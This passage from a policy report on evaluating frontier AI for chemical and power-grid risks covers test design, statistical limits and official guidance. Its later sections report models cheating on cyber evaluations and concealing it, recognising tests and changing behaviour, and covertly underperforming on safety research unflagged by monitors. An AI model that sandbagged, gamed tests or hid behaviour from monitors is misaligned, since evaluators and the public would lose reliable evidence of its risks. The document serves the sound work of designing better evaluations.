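Cloud laboratories are a particular concern because the customer never buys the precursors or equipment, so authorities that watch for suspicious purchases may see only part of what is happening. RAND, a research organisation, identified 15 organisations that run such laboratories, not all of them for chemistry. If a suspicious customer applied to 15 providers, and each independently rejected 90 per cent of such customers, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 79 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁵). Better screening at one company would hardly change that figure, but a shared list of rejected customers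 might lower it.

A testbed could evaluate the screening without any dangerous chemistry. A provider would agree to treat a few harmless compounds as if they were banned. Testers would then mix orders for these compounds with ordinary orders, and count how many orders for the supposedly banned compounds got through and how many legitimate customers the provider refused.

### Designing a chemical test

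Public evidence on chemistry is much more limited than on biology. The 2022 experiment predates today's chatbots and did not compare people with and without AI. CAISSI includes chemical abilities in its national security tests but has stopped publishing its research. OpenAI's 2025 policy on dangerous abilities treats biological and chemical risks as one category, and an agency can't tell from a combined rating how much of the risk comes from chemistry. To find out, an agency should ask companies for separate chemical results and expect to run some tests of its own.

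A good question set would concentrate on the practical problems that have stopped people in the past. Chemists who have scaled up industrial processes would write it better than people who know only the textbooks. Suppose a set has 160 questions about facts and 40 practical questions about why a procedure failed. People with ordinary web search correctly answer 85 per cent of the factual questions and 20 per cent of the practical ones. With AI, they answer 90 and 50 per cent. Their overall score rises only from 72 to 82 per cent, even though AI has more than doubled their score on the practical questions.

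Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results. Testers should block these answers for the comparison group, or that group will have AI too. They could add a third group that keeps the answers, to learn whether a frontier model offers more than an attacker would get from an everyday search.

Testers should also find out whether people notice when the model is wrong. A wrong product can look just like the right one, and telling them apart may take an instrument that a beginner doesn't have or can't read. Suppose a harmless procedure has ten steps, and the model has a 95 per cent chance of giving correct advice on each. If nobody checks the advice and any error ruins the attempt, about 60 per cent of attempts succeed. The success rate rises to about 78 per cent if the user catches and corrects half of the errors, and to about 95 per cent if the user catches nine in ten.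 The same model is therefore more useful to a trained chemist than one would expect from its accuracy alone.

To measure how often people catch a model's errors, testers can plant errors in advice about a harmless procedure and ask beginners and chemists to find them. They should then let both groups question the model about what went wrong. If the model corrects itself when a user describes an unexpected result, chemists could lose much of their advantage over beginners, and a test that scored only the model's first answer would miss this.

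AI agents need a different test, run in a simulated laboratory with no chemicals present. The agent gets a harmless target, a limited budget and a set of virtual instruments. Partway through, an instrument drifts out of calibration or a delivery turns out to be impure. The testers record whether the agent finishes, how many experiments it needs, and whether it notices the fault or keeps using bad data.

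Testers can check how realistic the simulator is by repeating a few harmless tasks in an automated laboratory. If the agent finishes 80 per cent of these tasks in the simulator but only 30 per cent in the laboratory, the simulator is too easy, and its scores should not go into a risk estimate until its designers find out why.

### When AI affects the controls of a chemical plant

Engineers usually give a hazardous process two layers of protection. The control system keeps temperature, pressure and flow near their targets. A separate safety system shuts the process down if it goes past a limit. The risk depends on both:

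dangerous events per year = times per year the safety system has to act × chance that it fails to act

Suppose the safety system has to act twice a year and fails one time in 100. That gives 0.02 dangerous events a year, or one every 50 years on average. The plant's owner then installs an AI tool that saves energy by running the process closer to its limit. The tool works as its vendor promised and never pushes the process past the limit itself, but small disturbances now do, so the safety system has to act ten times a year. The expected rate rises to one dangerous event every ten years.

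Testers who counted only dangerous events would struggle to detect the risk added by the tool. In ten simulated years, they would expect one such event with the tool and 0.2 without it, a difference that chance could easily hide. If they counted how often the safety system had to act, they would expect about 100 occasions with the tool and 20 without it, which would make the problem clear.

The formula works only if whatever disturbs the process cannot also disable the safety system. In 2017 attackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, so testers shouldn't assume the two are separate. They can connect a real safety controller to a simulated plant and check whether the AI tool, or an intruder using the tool's login, can change the controller's settings. They should also repeat the runs with false sensor readings, and with a red team using an AI agent like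 those in the PLC experiment described earlier. For each run, they can report how long the process stayed outside its limits and how much of the simulated chemical would have escaped.

The OPCW group recommends using AI to simulate chemical facilities and accidents for training inspectors. A testbed could use such simulations, but a simulation realistic enough to train an inspector may not reproduce how fast a reaction heats up. Process engineers would first have to compare it with records from a working plant.

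### The lapse of federal security rules for chemical sites

Finding a plant to work with has become harder since the federal rules on chemical-site security lapsed in July 2023. The rules had still not been restored in September 2026, when GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) reviewed the consequences. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of an American site that uses high-risk chemicals. Of about 45,000 sites with hazardous chemicals in 2023, CISA had classed some 3,200 as high-risk. Under the lapsed rules, these sites had to meet 18 security standards, including one on cybersecurity, and CISA was supposed to inspect them every two years.

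Owners now decide what security they need. CISA told GAO that it has no way to collect the information that would identify high-risk sites, and no power to make owners assess their own security. CISA has not studied the effects of the lapse. Even before the lapse, the rules had weaknesses. GAO found in 2020 that their cybersecurity guidance was more than ten years out of date. The lapse then stopped a planned update, according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*.

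Companies and officials told GAO that the most serious loss was the vetting of staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot search themselves. The programme was checking about 500,000 people when it ended and cost about $500,000 a year. DHS rejected GAO's recommendation for a voluntary replacement. Without this vetting, there is more reason to test whether an employee with access to the control room could use a frontier model to learn what the safety system would and wouldn't stop. Testers could give volunteers an operator's access to a simulated plant, and give half of them the model.

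CISA's ability to help has shrunk as well. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 a year later, and it has limited its on-site help after cyberattacks. The administration's budget summary for fiscal 2026 proposed ending ChemLock, CISA's voluntary programme of free security help for chemical sites, according to Chemical Facility Security News. In September 2026, GAO still described ChemLock as operating, though CISA had cut back some of its services during 2025.

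The chemical companies that volunteer for tests will probably have the best security. To make the simulated plant resemble a more typical site, engineers would want the old inspection records, which showed faults such as unmonitored intrusion alarms. When GAO asked to review the programme's data, CISA no longer had them in a readily accessible form, so the testers may have to rely on former inspectors' memories.

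## Reading the results and deciding what to do

An AI agent can finish hundreds of test runs without a failure and still fail every few days in a control room. Suppose it fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So 300 clean runs rule out failure rates above 1 per cent, but not a rate of 0.5 or 0.9 per cent. For an agent that makes 50 decisions a day, the limits work out like this:

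| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Five a day |
| 300 | 1% | One every two days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 20 days |
| 55,000 | 0.0055% | One a year |

A single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

An agent can also pass a test at the 95 per cent confidence level by luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If 20 vendors each submitted such an agent, on average one would pass.

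Testers often have fewer independent runs than they think. Suppose they run an agent ten times on each of 30 stored grid situations. If the agent either always handles a given situation or always fails it, the repeats add no information. Even if all 300 runs succeed, they count as only 30, and the agent might still fail in up to 10 per cent of situations.

NIST AI 800-3, statistical guidance published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A utility needs the second figure, because its grid will keep producing situations that weren't in the test. That figure has a wider margin of error, so one model may clearly beat another on the benchmark without clear evidence that it would do better on new questions.

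NIST also shows how to tell whether repeating questions is worthwhile. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Compared with the argument task, results on the table problems varied less when a question was repeated but more from one question to the next, so new questions are more useful than repeats in a test like that.

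### Why a score can mislead

Confidence limits account only for chance. A test can also give the wrong answer every time, because the testers set it up badly or because the model behaves differently when tested.

Weak elicitation remains a common fault in evaluations. AISI found that raising a model's token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25 per cent on software engineering tasks. Older models rarely benefited from a larger budget because they soon got stuck. Since November 2025, AISI has found that the newest models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cyber tasks. It still caps one set of cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens because otherwise the models succeed too often to be compared. AISI acknowledges that the capped scores understate what the models can do. These scores are useful for ranking models but are a poor basis for calling any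 of them safe.

A success rate that is still rising when the budget runs out is a sign of weak elicitation. Testers can rerun some of the tasks with ten times the budget, and if the score rises, they should report the original figure as a minimum. They should also try other tools and prompts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its results as a conservative lower bound, partly because it used only one simple agent set-up. AISI has published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* for this kind of work. Testers should adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and score the model on another, or the score will partly reflect how well the prompts fit the tasks they were adjusted on.

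A model may also have been trained on the test questions. The same paper on inference compute warns that newer models may have trained on some public questions from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, though it does not measure the effect. This contamination makes a grid tool look more reliable than it is and, in a misuse test, makes a frontier model look more dangerous than it is.

Testers can detect contamination by writing a fresh version of each public question. On the 118-bus grid, they could rename the buses and change the line ratings. If a model solves 92 of 100 public cases and 71 of 100 fresh ones, it has probably memorised some answers. The fresh cases might be harder, so the testers should try both sets on an older model that finished training before the public set appeared.

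*AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes models that look up answers online, which inflates scores in much the same way. According to NIST, CAISI built an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating. Other testers could do the same.

Some models recognise a test and change their behaviour. An agent might refuse an unsafe switching command on a simulated grid because it has worked out what the testers are looking for, then carry out the same command in a control room. Transformer reported that the independent evaluator Apollo Research had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but concluded that its tests revealed little about the model, because the model recognised them too often. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than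 GPT-6 Astra did.

A model that recognizes a test may behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that reason a lot about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests underestimated how well they behaved. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though the rates were wrong.

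A model's written reasoning may reveal that it has recognised a test, but a model can also recognise a test without saying so, so comparing its behaviour in two settings is a better check. A utility can run an agent on a simulated grid and in "shadow mode", where the agent receives live control-room data and its proposals go only to a log. If the agent is clearly more careful on the simulated grid, it may be able to tell the two apart. OpenAI notes that synthetic data and inconsistent replies from tools can reveal an artificial environment, so simulated meter readings should have the noise and gaps of real ones.

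A model may also score below its ability. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on coding tasks that looked like safety research, and about 16 per cent on matching tasks that looked like capabilities research. The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of it.

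When a testbed asks a model to attack a simulated utility, a low score could reflect reluctance rather than inability, and an attacker might find a way around that reluctance. Refusals are easy to count, but covert underperformance looks like ordinary failure because the model may invent obstacles or abandon solutions that were working. Testers can give the model the same technical task in two wordings, one about an attack and one about routine maintenance, and compare the scores.

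Testers who can retrain the model have a stronger check for deliberate underperformance. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes an experiment in which a team trained an open-weight model to give plausible wrong answers on command. Retraining it on ten verified answers recovered 83 to 99 per cent of its performance. A model that underperforms without such a command might be harder to correct. Still, if a little retraining raises a score sharply, the original score understated the model's ability.

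### Guidance from NIST and CAISSI

Official guidance covers running a test more fully than acting on the result. CAISI released a draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into choosing a goal and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. Researchers at Princeton commented that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate goal. An operator would find it hard to work with an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time but gives different answers to the same question.

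NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, issued its own practices for automated tests in July. These practices do not cover red-teaming, the problems specific to testing AI agents, or the interpretation of results.

AI 200-2, a draft from August 2026, may be more useful for a testbed. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The method applies to ordinary machine-learning models as well as language models and agents, so a utility could use it for both a demand forecaster and a switching agent. Comments on the draft closed on October 6.

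The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) is NIST's July 2026 programme for testing models on sequestered data. Organisations can submit a task with data that nobody else has seen, and developers can submit models for NIST to test on those data. NIST (2026) plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with a measure of uncertainty.

AITE is still small. It started with results from one model on three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It is in the first of four phases and is accepting very few new tests. A utility could offer photographs of damaged insulators, for example, but should first ask how NIST would protect them. NIST's *FAQs* say the agency will treat submitted data as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for sensitive but unclassified material, but AITE's road map lists adequate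 security for such data as a future aim.

The FAQs also warn users not to expect similar results on new data or tasks, so a good AITE score would be weak evidence that a tool would work well on the grid. The first tasks only involve analysing stored images, so they cannot test what happens after an agent opens a breaker.

NIST has begun work on a guide for operators of critical infrastructure, as a "profile" of its broader AI Risk Management Framework. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, plan to cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system in trouble loses performance gradually and warns its supervisors. They also describe monitoring for conditions outside an AI system's "verified regions of validity", the range in which testers have checked it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says that the framework itself is under revision.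 At the end of September, NIST's *Super intelligence* page still listed only the concept note, so for now utilities have to write their own requirements.

### From a score to a decision

Agencies and utilities should set their thresholds before a test, because people who have seen a disappointing result can usually find a reason to accept it. Crossing a threshold should lead to an action the organisation chose beforehand, though not necessarily a ban. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own policy, and released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. For the blackout test from the section on threats, the agency might decide in advance that a fail means asking the AI company for stronger safeguards and warning utilities about the routes the teams used. It also needs a plan for an inconclusive result, such as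 money set aside for 30 more teams.

A test result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A utility that retested such an update only for accuracy would have missed that it was worse at staying within limits.

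After an update, testers should rerun the old cases and compare the results case by case as well as in total. Suppose the old version of an agent handled 950 of 1,000 cases correctly and the new one handles 960. The new version may have fixed 40 failures and introduced 30 new ones. Operators who had learnt where the old version went wrong would then face 30 failures they don't know about. Utilities should therefore ask vendors for notice before any change to the underlying model, and for the right to keep the old version until they finish testing.

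Incidents during use show whether the test predicted real failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A utility can do the same if its staff record near misses as well as accidents.

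One named person should make the decision and sign it, because each member of a committee may assume that somebody else has read the test report. At a utility, this person could be the head of grid operations, who has the authority to disconnect an AI tool and would have to deal with any blackout it caused. The manager who bought the tool is a worse choice.

### An invented case: accurate enough to advise

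Suppose a utility is considering an agent that proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines. It would make 50 proposals a day, or 18,250 a year. Before the test, the head of grid operations sets three thresholds. Testers then draw 3,000 different overloads at random from simulations of the utility's grid and run the agent once on each.

| Measure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of overloads removed | At least 95% | 97% |
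| Blackouts a year if the agent acts alone | At most 1 | About 12, possibly 38 |
| Blackouts a year if operators decide | At most 1 | About 0.1, possibly 0.7 |

The agent passes on accuracy, but two of its 3,000 proposals would have blacked out part of a town. That rate would mean about 12 blackouts a year. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is 6.3/3,000, or 0.21 per cent, which would mean 38 a year.

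When the agent acts as an adviser, an automatic power-flow check and human operators can catch its mistakes. In separate trials, the power-flow check caught 1,900 of 2,000 planted errors, and operators caught 32 of 40 errors that had got past it. At these rates, the two checks together would stop 99 in 100 dangerous proposals. Operators' true catch rate could be as low as about 65 per cent, but even then the utility would expect at most 0.7 blackouts a year.

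The head of grid operations therefore allows the agent to advise and forbids it to act, on these conditions:

- The agent's login cannot operate a breaker, and every proposal goes through the automatic check.
- Operators stop using the agent when demand or temperature is outside the range in the test.
- Supervisors plant an occasional error during ordinary shifts and stop it before anyone carries it out, because operators may become less watchful when mistakes are rare.
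- Permission ends after a year, or as soon as the vendor changes the model.

After six months, engineers replay all 9,125 real proposals in a detailed simulation. Testers had predicted about six dangerous proposals, with an upper limit of 19. If the engineers find 31, the prediction was almost certainly wrong, because even if the expected number were 19, the chance of finding 31 or more would be less than 1 per cent. The head of grid operations should then suspend the agent while testers find out what their simulation left out.

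If the engineers find only four dangerous proposals, the prediction has held up, but the agent still shouldn't act alone. Six dangerous proposals in 12,125, counting the test, would mean about nine blackouts a year. The utility could instead test the agent for a narrower job in which mistakes are easy to reverse, such as small adjustments to a transformer's voltage setting.

### Secrecy and publication

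If a test is published, developers may train on its questions, deliberately or by accident, which can make later results unreliable. Publishing a detailed account of a successful attack can also help a real attacker. NIST says it withholds AITE's data to keep them out of models' training and to make use of data that should not circulate publicly. Both reasons apply more strongly to the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409, since its tasks could reveal which weaknesses the NSA considers most serious.

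However, outsiders cannot inspect the classified benchmark and correct its mistakes. Benchmarks can easily contain them. The section on agents describes a grading program that marked three agents wrong even though they had located a fault correctly. A similar mistake in the classified benchmark could let a dangerous model avoid review or delay a harmless one. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists wants research centres with security clearance to check the NSA's work. It accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable.

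De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and keep some technical details secret, but objects to secrecy about the process. Roughly 100 organisations have early access to models, and nobody has published how the government chose them. An export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days that summer, and customers had no way to foresee it.

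De Mooy wants the government to publish what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last and what outcomes are possible. A developer would get written reasons and a right of appeal, and the public would get yearly figures on the number, length and results of reviews. She cites export control as a precedent, because the government has for decades published which encryption key lengths need its approval while keeping its assessment methods classified.

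The precedent fits AI only in part. An engineer can read an encryption key's length from a product's design, but a developer has to test a model to learn how well it attacks networks, so a published pass mark would mean little without the test. The government could still name the abilities that count, such as taking over a corporate network without human help. The yearly figures would be of almost no use to attackers. Announcing that a particular model had failed is riskier if people can already use it, because criminals would learn which model to try.

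An energy testbed could publish the version it tested, the verdict, its thresholds, the number of independent runs and the confidence limits. The vendor and the utilities that use the product would also need the details of each failure. The test cases could stay secret while they are in use. If a testbed with 1,000 cases replaced 200 each year and published the old ones, outside engineers could check the grading for mistakes, and developers could not train on the cases still in use. Cases that reveal a real utility's weak points would have to stay secret even after they are replaced, but security-cleared reviewers from another laboratory could check them.
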